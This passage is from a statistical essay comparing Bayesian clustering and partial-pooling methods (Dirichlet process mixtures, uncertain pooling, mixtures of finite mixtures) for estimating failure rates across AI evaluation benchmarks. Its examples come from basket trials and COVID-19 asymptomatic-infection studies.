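Daniells and colleagues also describe a calibrated version, due to Chu and Yuan, which sets $\sigma^2$ from a chi-squared statistic that measures how much the results disagree. For A and B alone the statistic is about 0.2, and adding C raises it to about 18. The usual tuning is meant to stop nearly all borrowing when one result deviates, so including C can prevent borrowing between A and B.

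Bernardo, a statistician at the University of Valencia, justifies hierarchical models using exchangeability and theorems like de Finetti's. This argument doesn't require the population of rates to be normal or Beta, so it supports a Dirichlet process mixture just as much as the ordinary model.

The smooth shape is a reasonable assumption when the rates differ because of many small causes, such as the wording of prompts or the strictness of grading. In that case there are no clusters to find, and a model with only a centre and a spread is easier to estimate. The extra flexibility of a Dirichlet process may also add little. In *Bayesian pooling for analyzing categorical data from small areas*, simpler pooling models fitted bone-density data about as well as their Dirichlet process versions.

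### Joining the group or standing alone

Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model in 2016 to deal with results that don't belong with the rest. Each result either joins a common hierarchical group or has a prior of its own:

$$\text{logit}(\theta_i) \sim \begin{cases} N(\mu, \sigma^2) & \text{with probability } \pi_i \\ N(m_i, \nu_i) & \text{with probability } 1-\pi_i. \end{cases}$$

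The stand-alone prior is usually weak. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) gives the recommended variance as $1/\rho + 1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is a plausible guess at the rate. A prior with this variance carries about as much information as a single observation. Analysts rarely know beforehand which results belong together, so the usual advice is to set every $\pi_i$ to 0.5.

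To compare how the rules group A, B and C, we can simplify them all by assuming that results in the same group share exactly the same rate and that each separate rate has a flat prior. The Bayes factors for merging are then the ones already computed, and the rules differ only in their priors over the groupings.

With $\pi_i = 0.5$, there are eight equally likely ways for three results to join the group or stand alone. In four of them, at most one result joins, so no results share information. A and B both join in two of the eight, so their prior chance of sharing is one in four, compared with one in two under the Dirichlet process at $\alpha = 1$. Given the data, their chance of sharing rises to 67%, compared with 89% under the Dirichlet process mixture.

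Daniells and colleagues expect fixed weights of 0.5 to allow too much borrowing from results that really differ. Their modification sets each $\pi_i$ from the average similarity between that result's posterior and the others'. For A, B and C, the formula gives weights of about 0.41, 0.42 and 0.03. The modification also has a cut-off that excludes any result whose observed rate is too far from all the others. A cut-off of 20 percentage points excludes C and raises the weights for A and B to 0.79. The modification makes the model more responsive, but it uses the same counts twice, to help set the prior and to supply the likelihood.

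The model's main limitation is that its single common group can't represent two separate pairs, which matters once there are four or more results. The analyst can add more groups but must decide how many. Kitabayashi, Sato and Hirakawa (2024), in *BUPD*, tested a version with two groups, one for ineffective and one for effective treatments, and counted ten settings that the analyst must choose in advance.

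*Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials enabling joint evaluation of toxicity* (Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng, 2026) extends the model to two outcomes, so that a basket can borrow information from the others on toxicity but not on efficacy.

### Sharing pair by pair

The multisource exchangeability model replaces common groups with a symmetric matrix of zeros and ones that indicates whether each pair of results shares a rate. In *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions*, Kane, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe software that averages over these matrices. They object that an ordinary hierarchical model tends to borrow either equally from every source or hardly at all, because it uses one set of parameters for all the differences.

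The number of matrices grows very quickly. A fourth result adds three new yes-or-no relationships and multiplies the count by eight, and a tenth adds nine and multiplies it by 512. For $J$ results there are $2^{J(J-1)/2}$ matrices:

| Results | Pairwise matrices | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 64 | 15 |
| 8 | 268,435,456 | 4,140 |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 115,975 |

There are more matrices than partitions because the pairwise answers don't have to form groups. A can share with B, and B with C, without A sharing with C. This is impossible if sharing means having exactly equal rates, but it makes sense if it means being similar enough to borrow from. The software described by Kane and colleagues has to run a separate clustering algorithm to get groups from the most probable matrix.

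Estimating one result's rate requires only that result's row of the matrix, which has $2^{J-1}$ possible patterns, or 512 for ten results. A's row has four patterns: A shares with neither B nor C, only B, only C, or both. If these start out equally likely, the probability that A shares with B is 89%, almost the same as under the Dirichlet process mixture.

The full matrix of sharing probabilities requires more caution. Kane and colleagues calculate the probability of a whole matrix as the product of its rows, and the pair A and B appears in both A's row and B's row. The calculation therefore counts the Bayes factor of 8.2 for their agreement twice, which raises the probability that A and B share to 98.5%. An evaluator should not read that figure as an ordinary co-clustering probability.

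### A prior on partitions

Uncertain pooling is the method most similar to the Dirichlet process mixture. Malec and Sedransk introduced it in 1992, and Evans and Sedransk improved it in 2001 in *Combining data from experiments that may be similar*. The method puts a prior directly on the partitions, often treating them all as equally likely. Within a cluster, the true values vary around a common centre with variance $\delta^2$, so they are similar but not equal.

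Cahoy and Sedransk (2022), in *Combining Data from Surveys and Related Sources*, apply the method to estimates $\hat{y}_i$ with known sampling variances $V_i$. If all partitions start out equally likely and $\delta^2$ is given, the posterior probability of a partition with $K$ clusters is proportional to

$$e^{-K/2} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in k} \frac{(\hat{y}_i - \bar{y}_k)^2}{V_i + \delta^2}\right),$$

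where $\bar{y}_k$ is the weighted mean of cluster $k$. The second factor rewards clusters whose members agree. It can only improve when a cluster splits, so the first factor charges for each extra cluster.

The penalty for an extra cluster is small. Merging two clusters removes one factor of $e^{-1/2}$, so even perfect agreement makes the merged partition at most 1.65 times as probable as the split one, however many trials there are. By contrast, two results of 2 failures in 50 gave a Bayes factor of 9.9 in favour of merging under a flat base distribution, and the maximum keeps rising with the number of trials. With $\delta^2$ set to zero and the usual sampling variances, uncertain pooling gives only about a 60% probability that A and B belong together. The method can produce strong evidence against a merger but only weak evidence for one, because it is designed to assume very little about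 where the cluster centres lie.

In return, the method needs little prior input. Cahoy and Sedransk specify only a prior on partitions and a prior on $\delta^2$, whereas the Dirichlet process software they used required six further values that three surveys did not provide enough information to set. The method also suits an analyst who trusts one source most and wants to add only data that agree with it. Averaging over the partitions then determines how much each other source contributes.

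### Equal, or only nearly equal?

The main structural difference is that the basic Dirichlet process mixture makes the rates in a cluster exactly equal, while uncertain pooling and the common group of the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model only make them similar.

Assuming that rates are exactly equal can make a model too confident. Suppose one benchmark gives 6 failures in 200 trials and another gives 14 in 200, or 3% and 7%. The Bayes factor for merging them is about 3.5 in favour of a shared rate. If they share a rate, its 95% interval is about 3.3% to 7.6%, which excludes the 3% observed on the first benchmark. An evaluator who believed that the true rates differed by a few points would not want the first benchmark's interval to narrow and shift that much. Averaging over the partitions helps, but each partition still treats the two rates as either identical or unrelated.

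The remedy is a looser model like Lee's, in which the members of a cluster share a mean instead of a rate. Cahoy and Sedransk (2022), in *Bayesian inference for asymptomatic COVID-19 infection rates*, give a version of uncertain pooling for counts in which the rates in each cluster follow a Beta distribution. The same layer fits into a Dirichlet process mixture:

$$y_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i), \quad \theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(q\mu_i,\, q(1-\mu_i)), \quad \mu_i \sim G, \quad G \sim \text{DP}(\alpha, G_0).$$

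Results in the same cluster now have the same $\mu_i$, but each has its own $\theta_i$. Like $\kappa$, $q$ is a weight measured in trials. As $q$ grows without limit, the model returns to exactly equal rates within each cluster. If every result falls into one cluster, the model becomes an ordinary hierarchical model with a weight of $q$.

With $q = 50$, the rates in a cluster with a mean of 6% have a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points. For A and B the merging Bayes factor falls from 8.2 to 6.2, because similar counts are now weaker evidence of a common cluster. For A and C it rises from 0.011 to 0.18, because different counts are also weaker evidence against one. At $\alpha = 1$ the posterior probabilities of the five partitions change as follows:

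| Partition | Exactly equal rates | Similar rates ($q = 50$) |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C} | 0.884 | 0.70 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0.108 | 0.11 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| {B, C}, {A} | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| {A, C}, {B} | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Grouping all three results together was nearly impossible before, but is now slightly more probable than keeping all three apart. It also does less harm, because C no longer has to have the same rate as A and B. Given the cluster's mean, each result's estimated rate is halfway between that mean and its own observed rate, because the prior has the same weight as the result's 50 trials.

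The drawback is that "in the same cluster" no longer has a fixed meaning. A wide enough spread would let almost any results form one cluster, and with few results it is hard to tell from the counts whether a difference comes from spread within a cluster or a gap between clusters. The evaluator has to decide how far apart two failure rates can be and still count as similar. Cahoy and Sedransk instead put a prior on $q$ and average over it, which requires a more complicated sampler.

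Some designs for basket trials add the spread in two steps. *Mixture of Finite Mixtures Model for Basket Trial* (2020) first groups the baskets with a relative of the Dirichlet process, then fits a hierarchical model within each group. The method based on response trajectories also clusters first and borrows only within the groups it finds. Working in two steps is simpler to run and explain, but if the second step takes one grouping as given, it ignores the chance that the grouping is wrong. *Bayesian local exchangeability design for phase II basket trials* (2021) takes a middle course by inferring the blocks from the data and using the similarity of the baskets within a block to determine how much they borrow.

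### Which rule suits which data?

If the rates form one loose group, the ordinary hierarchical model should do best, since its assumptions are then correct. A Dirichlet process mixture that treats the rates within each cluster as exactly equal would have to approximate the group with several artificial clusters, and could make the intervals within each one too narrow. Letting rates vary within clusters removes most of this disadvantage.

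Rules that work with partitions do better when the results form two tight groups. Suppose three results each have 3 failures in 50 trials and three others each have 15 in 50. The ordinary model has a single centre, here at 18%, where there are no results. Matching the observed spread gives that centre a weight of about 9 trials, so the model moves every estimate about two points toward it, and each estimate is about as precise as if it came from 59 trials. A model that found the two groups could use all 150 trials in each. Cahoy and Sedransk use this case to argue against a single centre. The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model could pool one of the groups but would need a second common group for the other.

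That model works best when there is one outlier, which it leaves alone while the other results keep borrowing from one another. A model by Chakraborty and colleagues, with one centre but two possible spreads, also handles this case well, although Cahoy and Sedransk note that it can't take advantage of clusters. The Dirichlet process mixture should also do well with one outlier, because its prior favours one large cluster with a few results left over. No rule can reliably recognise an outlier from very little data. In simulated trials with about 12 patients per basket, Kitabayashi and colleagues found that the pairwise model pulled the estimate for a single effective basket too strongly toward those for five ineffective ones.

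Clustering is hardest when the true rates form a smooth gradient, as in one scenario Kitabayashi and colleagues simulated, with rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Any partition of these rates separates some neighbours that are as close as others it groups together. Averaging over partitions softens the breaks between clusters, as it did for result D, but the clusters still don't correspond to real groups. The ordinary hierarchical model avoids breaks, and the pairwise model can let neighbours share information without linking the lowest and highest rates. If the gradient follows something the evaluator has measured, such as task difficulty, a regression on that variable would use information that all four rival methods leave out in their basic forms.

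## How far do prior settings and sample size decide what is pooled?

The 0.887 probability that A and B share a failure rate assumes α = 1, a flat base distribution and 50 trials per result. Given these, the rules of probability determine how to average over the partitions, but they don't determine the settings. Different reasonable settings can lead to different pooling decisions for the same counts.

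### The concentration parameter

In the restaurant process, the $i$-th result opens a new cluster with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i-1)$, however the earlier results are seated. The expected number of clusters among $J$ results is therefore

$$E(K) = \sum_{i=1}^{J} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1}.$$

For eight results this gives about 1.2, 2.7 and 6.1 clusters at α = 0.1, 1 and 10. The same three values have the following effects on A (2 failures in 50), B (3 in 50) and C (15 in 50), still with a flat base distribution:

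| | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that A and B share a rate | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Posterior probability that A and B share a rate | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Estimated failure rate for B | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Probability that B's rate exceeds 10% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 15.6% |

B's estimated rate hardly changes, but the risk that its rate exceeds 10% nearly doubles between α = 1 and α = 10. An evaluator who holds a model back when that risk is above one in ten would release it at α = 0.1 or α = 1 but hold it back at α = 10. The risk is slightly higher at α = 0.1 than at α = 1 because all three results then have a 3% probability of being pooled, and pooling with C raises B's estimated rate.

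When only two results are considered, the posterior odds that they share a rate are the merging Bayes factor divided by α. A and B have a Bayes factor of 8.2, so they probably share a rate if α is below 8.2. An evaluator could report this break-even value so that readers who prefer another α can see whether they would reach a different conclusion.

Three results provide very little information for estimating α from the data instead. The counts for A, B and C are only 1.1 times as probable at α = 1 as at α = 10. With two results, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α is always zero (complete pooling) if the Bayes factor is above 1 and infinity (no pooling) if it is below 1. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that maximum-likelihood estimates of α can easily end up at these extremes.

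### The base distribution

Changing the base distribution can matter as much. Suppose the evaluator expects most failure rates to be low and replaces the flat Beta(1, 1) with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. The Bayes factor for merging A and B falls from 8.2 to about 1.6. At α = 1, their co-clustering probability falls from 0.89 to 0.61.

This happens because two separate clusters are much less likely to both have low failure rates under the flat base distribution than under Beta(1, 9). Under the flat distribution, a new cluster has a failure rate below 10% with probability 10%, and two separate clusters both do with probability 1%, so a single low rate is ten times as probable as two separate low rates. Under Beta(1, 9), these probabilities are about 61% and 38%, a ratio of only 1.6. The exact Bayes factors are close to these two ratios.

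A vague base distribution therefore favours merging, although analysts usually choose one to stay neutral. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*, describe the same effect for mixtures of normal distributions, where a wider prior on the means leads to fewer clusters. They trace it to the Bartlett–Lindley paradox, in which vaguer priors on parameters count against the model with more parameters. For failure rates the effect has no upper limit. Beta(0.01, 0.01), which some analysts would call uninformative, puts nearly all its probability very close to 0 or 1 and gives a Bayes factor of about 75 for merging A and B.

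In Lee's simulated trials at 100 sites, widening the prior on the overall mean lowered the average number of clusters in all 45 conditions, but the accuracy of the individual site estimates changed little. In real data on small classes in 79 schools, the probability that all the schools formed one cluster rose from 6% to 32% when two scale priors were widened together.

An evaluator with good evidence that failure rates are usually low should use it to set the base distribution, but this choice also affects the estimated rates. If C has its own cluster, its estimated failure rate is 30.8% under the flat distribution and 26.7% under Beta(1, 9). A prior that favors low failure rates makes the model less likely to merge A with B, and it also lowers the estimate for C, the most alarming result.

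### Few trials and many trials

Suppose one result has no failures and another has failures in 20% of its trials. The Bayes factor for merging them depends heavily on how many trials each had:

| Trials per result | Failures | Merging Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 and 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0 and 4 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0 and 10 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0 and 20 | 0.000017 |

With ten trials each, the evidence slightly favours a shared rate, but with a hundred each, it is about 59,000 to 1 against. A merger can therefore mean that two rates are close, or that nobody has run enough trials to tell them apart. The co-clustering probability doesn't distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator should report it alongside the number of trials and the interval computed from each result alone.

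When there are few trials, pooling also depends heavily on α. For 0 in 10 and 2 in 10, the probability of a shared rate is 0.93 at α = 0.1, 0.58 at α = 1 and 0.12 at α = 10. For 0 in 100 and 20 in 100, it is below 0.0002 at all three. Larger clusters also have a higher prior probability of gaining a new member, so a result with little data tends to be pooled with the largest group it does not clearly contradict. Whoever selects the results therefore has some influence over which ones are pooled.

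Very large samples cause the opposite problem. For two results with observed failure rates of 3% and 4%, the Bayes factor favors merging by about 14 to 1 with 100 trials each and 23 to 1 with 1,000, but favors separating them by about 11 to 1 with 10,000. The one-point difference may matter just as little at 10,000 trials as at 1,000, but the model with exactly equal rates within a cluster tests only whether the rates differ at all. The looser model, which lets rates vary within a cluster, avoids this problem.

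### Would more results reveal the true number of clusters?

When α is fixed, the prior's influence on the number of clusters does not fade as results accumulate.

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, proved this in about the simplest possible case. All the observations come from one normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the model knows that variance, so the right answer is one cluster. With α = 1 the argument runs as follows:

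1. The prior probability that all $n$ observations are in one cluster is $1/n$.
2. There are $n$ ways to split off a single observation, each with prior probability $1/(n(n-1))$. Together they have probability $1/(n-1)$, slightly more than the single cluster has.
3. Splitting one observation off makes the data less probable, but in a large sample only by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ at most.
4. The partitions with one observation split off therefore keep a fixed share of the posterior probability, however large $n$ becomes.

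The bound in the proof keeps the posterior probability of one cluster below about 74% in the limit. Miller and Harrison then extended the argument to partitions that split off more than one observation. Those that split off two add about half as much as those that split off one, those that split off three add about a third as much, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the posterior probability of one cluster, the correct answer, goes to zero.

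*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) contains a broader theorem that covers binomial counts with any continuous base distribution. (The Pitman–Yor process generalises the Dirichlet process by adding one parameter.) As more results arrive from a fixed number of true rates, the posterior probability of that number does not converge to 1.

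Miller and Harrison think the inconsistency comes mainly from the prior on cluster sizes, not the prior on the number of clusters, even though that number grows without limit as results are added. Given the number of clusters, the Dirichlet process makes a few large clusters and some tiny ones much more probable than other splits, so putting one more observation in its own cluster always remains fairly probable. They regard the inconsistency as a misuse of the model, not a defect in it, since Dirichlet process mixtures estimate the overall distribution very well. But the misuse was common, and biologists had used such a model to infer how many distinct populations a species has, including in a study of 216 impalas. Officials may rely on such studies when they make conservation policy.

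*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) shows that when data come from $K$ true components, the share of observations outside the $K$ largest clusters shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The number of clusters still grows with the logarithm of the sample size, as it does under the prior. The proof covers smooth families such as the normal, with a fixed α. In such cases an analyst can rely on the large clusters, but not on the number of clusters as an estimate of $K$.

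### What this means for a dozen results

In these theorems, the sample size is the number of results, because each result is one draw from the unknown distribution of rates. The number of trials per result stays fixed. A safety evaluation usually has few results, perhaps a dozen, but each can have many trials.

With α = 1 and a flat base distribution, the prior probability that twelve results all share the same failure rate is one in twelve. If each result has 3 failures in 50 trials, the posterior probability is about 80%. If each has 60 failures in 1,000 trials, it is above 95%. When some of the rates are equal and the number of results stays the same, adding trials makes the model converge on the correct partition, even at a fixed α.

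The tiny extra clusters are also a smaller problem with informative counts. In the normal example each observation is a single noisy number, so giving it its own cluster lowers its probability only slightly. A result with 3 failures in 50 is about twelve times as probable in a large cluster with a 6% failure rate as in a cluster of its own. The theorem still holds for such counts, because this ratio does not grow as results are added. But in the example of twelve results with 3 failures in 50 each, the partitions that split off a single result together have only about a tenth of the probability of complete pooling. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) makes the general point that poor behaviour in the limit need not cause major problems in samples of ordinary size.

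Analysts often ignore very small clusters to get a better count of clusters, and Miller and Harrison report that this tends to help. With only a dozen results this is risky, because a cluster of one, like the one containing C, might be the only benchmark on which the model fails badly.

### Two ways to restore consistency

The first remedy is to put a prior on α and update it with the data. When α is fixed, each extra cluster multiplies a partition's prior weight by α, regardless of the number of results. With a prior on α, this factor becomes an average over the values of α that remain plausible, and Ascolani and colleagues prove that it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of results. In some cases this is enough for the posterior to concentrate on the right number of clusters, and the posterior for α then converges to zero.

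These proofs need strong conditions. The main theorem covers distributions with a bounded range, such as the uniform, and requires that the true groups not overlap. The prior on α must also have a thin enough upper tail. In one worked example with a single true group, a Gamma prior satisfies the theorem if its rate parameter is at least 38, which for a shape of 1 means an average α of about 0.026. Under that prior, any two results have a 97% chance of sharing a rate before the data are considered. Applied to A, B and C, it raises the posterior probability of complete pooling from 0.3% to about 11% and lowers C's estimated rate to 28.8%. The theorem does not show that a prior has to be this strong, but a prior chosen to guarantee the right number of groups as the number of results grows without limit could be a poor choice when there are only three results.

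Going from 12 results to 1,200 raises the natural logarithm from about 2.5 to 7.1, so a hundredfold increase in data shrinks the factor only about threefold.

The second remedy is to put a prior directly on the number of underlying rates. Miller and Harrison call the result a mixture of finite mixtures. The model draws the number of components $k$ from a prior that the analyst chooses, then draws the components' weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter γ. It draws a rate for each component from the base distribution and assigns each result to a component. Some components may get no results, so there can be fewer clusters than components.

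Miller and Harrison show that this model has its own restaurant process. A new result joins a cluster of $m$ results with probability proportional to $m + \gamma$, instead of $m$. It opens a new cluster with probability proportional to

$$\gamma\,\frac{V_n(t+1)}{V_n(t)}, \qquad V_n(t) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{k(k-1)\cdots(k-t+1)}{\gamma k(\gamma k+1)\cdots(\gamma k+n-1)}\,p(k),$$

where $t$ is the current number of clusters, $n$ is the number of results including the new one, and $p(k)$ is the prior on the number of components. The $V_n(t)$ values take almost no time to compute, so the Gibbs sampler for a Dirichlet process mixture needs only small changes.

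This prior favors uneven splits less strongly than the Dirichlet process does. With ten results and γ = 1, the nine-and-one splits are together twice as probable as the five-and-five splits, compared with more than five times as probable under the Dirichlet process. If the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind, the model also converges on the true number of components for almost all parameter values.

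The analyst still has to choose $p(k)$ and γ. If one, two and three components are equally likely and γ = 1, the probability that A and B share a rate is 0.96, compared with 0.89 under the Dirichlet process at α = 1. The difference comes mostly from the prior, which gives A and B a 72% chance of sharing a rate before the analyst sees any data.

Neither remedy works if the assumed shape of the clusters is wrong. Miller and Harrison warn that the number of clusters can then grow without limit as data accumulate, and Ascolani and colleagues expect even a small error to have this effect. A model makes this error if it treats the failure rates in a cluster as identical when they are only similar. A third option is to correct the count afterwards. In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) prove that several related priors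 are also inconsistent, and extend to those priors a post-processing step that gives a consistent estimate.

When the data are informative, the choice of model can make little difference. Miller and Harrison fitted a Dirichlet process mixture and a mixture of finite mixtures to the activity of 1,081 genes in 72 leukaemia patients. Both produced three clusters that closely matched the three known subtypes, and their co-clustering matrices were indistinguishable. Data on the velocities of 82 galaxies were much less decisive, and the mixture of finite mixtures gave no number of components a probability above 20%.

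### Choosing the prior on α

Most analysts use a Gamma prior for α. Gamma($a$, $b$) has mean $a/b$, and several versions have a reputation for being vague. Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, review them and find problems with each. Three of these priors, applied to one pair of results at a time, give very different answers:

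| Prior on α | Chance that two results share a rate, before the data | After 2/50 and 3/50 | After 0/10 and 2/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.01, 0.01) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gamma(1, 1) | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Gamma(0.525, 0.046) | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The first prior is nearly flat on the logarithm of α. Vicentini and Jermyn prove that as both its settings approach zero, the prior probability of a single cluster approaches 1. The second is a common default. The third comes from a method by Dorazio that makes the distribution of the number of clusters among ten results as close to uniform as a Gamma prior allows. This third prior gives odds of more than two to one against any particular pair of results sharing a rate.

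Vicentini and Jermyn object to choosing α from a belief about the number of clusters, because the same belief then requires a new prior whenever the sample size changes. Dorazio's method, for example, gives an average α of about 6 for five results and 18 for fifteen. They propose stating beliefs about the largest weights in the stick-breaking construction instead, because those weights do not depend on the number of results.

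Lee (2026) starts from the cluster count but checks the weights as well. The analyst states how many clusters to expect among a fixed set of units and how uncertain that number is. A program finds the Gamma prior with the matching mean and variance, and then reports the probability that a randomly chosen unit belongs to a component with more than half the total weight:

$$P(W > 0.5) = \left(\frac{b}{b + \log 2}\right)^{a}.$$

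If an analyst expects about five clusters among 50 units, with moderate uncertainty, the matching prior is Gamma(1.41, 1.08). This prior gives a randomly chosen unit a 50% chance of belonging to a component that holds more than half the mixture's weight, which would surprise someone who had pictured five groups of similar size. Lee's compromise prior lowers that chance to 40% but raises the expected number of clusters to 5.9. A single α governs both the number of clusters and their relative sizes, so the analyst's beliefs about the two can conflict, and some combinations of beliefs are impossible to match. For example, with twelve results and an average of about three clusters, no prior on α can bring the standard deviation of the number of clusters much below 1.2.

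Which of the two approaches suits an evaluation depends on whether its set of tests is fixed. An evaluator can reasonably say how many distinct failure rates to expect in a fixed set. Beliefs about the weights are easier to carry over when tests keep being added and the analysis has to stay comparable.

Lee's simulations show how much the choice of prior can affect the number of clusters found. With noisy estimates from 100 sites, the default Gamma(1, 1) prior gave about 1.5 clusters on average, whether the data came from 5, 10 or 30 components. With 30 components and a prior with an expected value of 30 clusters, the model found about 25. The typical error in the individual site estimates differed by at most 1.2% across the five priors tested, but the 99th percentile of the estimated effects changed more than the median. Safety evaluators care most about the worst results, so they should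 compare the estimates for those results under several priors.

Decisions made before the clustering can matter more than prior settings or sample size. In the school data, switching from Gamma(1, 1) to the compromise prior raised the average number of clusters from 2.0 to 4.5, but the same three schools had effects clearly different from zero under both priors. Changing how the analyst calculated each school's effect and standard error raised the number of such schools from 3 to 22. The closest equivalent in an AI evaluation is deciding whether to count repeated attempts at one task as independent trials, which affects every Bayes factor in the analysis.

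## How well has cluster-based pooling worked in medicine?

Statisticians have tested clustering models on real medical data and in simulations. Real data show how a model performs on messy studies, but the true rates are unknown. In a simulation, the statistician sets the true rates and can measure each estimate's error. In both settings, clustering helps most when the rates form a few well-separated groups and each result has plenty of data. Otherwise it often does no better than simpler methods.

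### Infections without symptoms

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities needed to know what share of infected people had no symptoms. If these people cause most transmission, isolating only those who feel ill won't stop the disease. Published estimates ranged from 6% to 96%, yet several reviews combined studies into one average. Cahoy and Sedransk suspected that the studies had no common rate. They reanalysed four sets of studies using uncertain pooling, its version for counts, and a Dirichlet process mixture.

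The first set has five studies from an early review. The last two columns come from the Dirichlet process mixture at two values of its precision parameter $M$, which is the same as α.

| Study | Cases without symptoms | Observed | Uncertain pooling | $M = 1/5$ | $M = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 13 | 30.8% | 33.7% | 29.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 13 of 23 | 56.5% | 58.2% | 65.5% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 18 of 83 | 21.7% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 23.8% |
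| 4 | 40 of 60 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 70.1% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 130 of 166 | 78.3% | 77.6% | 74.3% | 76.9% |

Under uncertain pooling, the partition that puts all five studies together has a posterior probability of one in 250,000. The partitions that put at least four of the five together have a combined probability of only about one in 9,000. Cahoy and Sedransk also fitted a model with a single group and simulated new data from it. The simulated studies disagreed as much as the real ones only about 3 times in 100,000. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 9% to 91%, which is too wide to be of much use to a health authority.

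Cahoy and Sedransk say there are 37 ways to partition five studies, but the correct number is 52. They may have overlooked the partitions into two pairs and a single study, since there are exactly 15 of those. The case against complete pooling survives, because adding partitions to the comparison could only lower the probability of complete pooling. The evidence on smaller groups is less secure. In the simplest Dirichlet process mixture, with a flat base distribution, equal rates within clusters and α = 1, the most probable partition of the five studies' counts is {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5}, at 21%, which is one of the 15 they may have overlooked.

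### What the concentration parameter did

At $M = 1/5$ the estimates form two groups, with studies 1 and 3 below 30% and the other three above 65%. The estimate for study 2 is in the upper group, nine percentage points from the value its own data give. At $M = 5$ the groups are less distinct, and the estimates are close to those from uncertain pooling. The simplest model shows why, because it gives the partition {1, 3}, {2, 4, 5} a probability of 55% at α = 1/5 and only 1% at α = 5.

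This version of the model still pools studies when $M$ is large. Cahoy and Sedransk used a normal base distribution on the log-odds scale and fitted its mean and variance to the five studies. The estimate for a study in its own cluster therefore still moves toward the common centre, as in an ordinary hierarchical model. This explains why the estimate for study 1 is higher, and further from the observed 30.8%, at $M = 5$ than at $M = 1/5$.

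In another set, of seven studies that found cases by screening, the model pooled nearly everything. For any $M$ between 0.001 and 1, all seven estimates were about 31%, the same as the rate from adding up the counts (94 of 303). At $M = 6$ they ranged from 25% to 35%. A check of the single-group model found no conflict with the data. But two of the seven studies had only two and four cases, so they would have been consistent with almost any common rate. Under uncertain pooling, their 95% intervals run from 12% to 84% and from 15% to 78%.

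### Two groups of studies on children

The clearest clusters appeared in eleven studies of infected children, with 1,152 cases in total. The most likely cluster contains four studies, in which 82 of 154 children (53%) had no symptoms. The next most likely contains six studies, in which 130 of 962 (14%) had none. The remaining study, with 10 of 36 (28%), lies between the two. Complete pooling, which puts all eleven studies in one cluster, has a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Adding up all the counts gives 19%, which is close to the lower group's rate mainly because one study contributed 728 of the cases. The 95% interval for the overall rate, from 15% to 45%, excludes both groups' rates.

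Not every study clearly belongs to its group. In one study in the lower group, 1 of 9 children had no symptoms, and the study's interval under uncertain pooling runs from 4% to 55%, which includes both group rates. The Dirichlet process estimate for this study is 17% at $M = 1/6$ and 20% at $M = 6$, so most of the estimate comes from the other studies.

Cahoy and Sedransk then tested the models on clearly separated data by picking six of the eleven studies, three from each group. The estimates stayed near 14% for one group and 50% for the other over a wide range of the concentration parameter $M$. If groups disappear when an analyst changes this parameter slightly, that is a sign that the data do not determine them.

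Nobody established why the children's studies split into two groups. Cahoy and Sedransk suggested looking for features that distinguish the groups and, without such evidence, running a separate meta-analysis on each. But only three of the eleven papers gave the children's age distribution. The review listed only the number of cases and the percentage of boys for each study, and adding these to the model did not help.

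The rates of 14% and 53% may differ partly because the studies defined "asymptomatic" differently, in which case both could be right. A person without symptoms on the day of the test may fall ill three days later. The review *Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infection* therefore separates people who never develop symptoms from people who have not developed them yet, and requires at least seven days of follow-up to tell them apart.

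Later reviewers became more careful about giving a single rate. *Occurrence, transmission of asymptomatic vs symptomatic COVID-19 infections* (Mathias, 2022) reports that an update of the review behind the screening studies included 130 studies by 2022. The update did not calculate an overall rate because the studies varied too much, but reported that the middle half of the rates lay between 14% and 50%.

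### Why did the authors prefer uncertain pooling?

Cahoy and Sedransk worried that a Dirichlet process mixture has too many settings for five to eleven studies, and that the results would depend on those settings. They tried a few fixed values of $M$ instead of giving it a prior. They also replaced the mean and variance of the base distribution with maximum-likelihood estimates. This avoids choosing priors for them, but treats them as known when they may have been estimated from as few as five studies. Uncertain pooling needs fewer settings, and it gave similar results under two quite different priors on the spread within clusters.

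This is a good argument about convenience, but it doesn't show that uncertain pooling is more accurate, since nobody knows the true rates. Both methods treat each study's standard error as known, even for the study with two cases. The third model avoids this by using the binomial counts, and its results were similar for large studies but somewhat different for small ones. For the study with 1 child in 9, the third model's interval runs from 7% to 41%, instead of 4% to 55%.

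### One drug, several cancers

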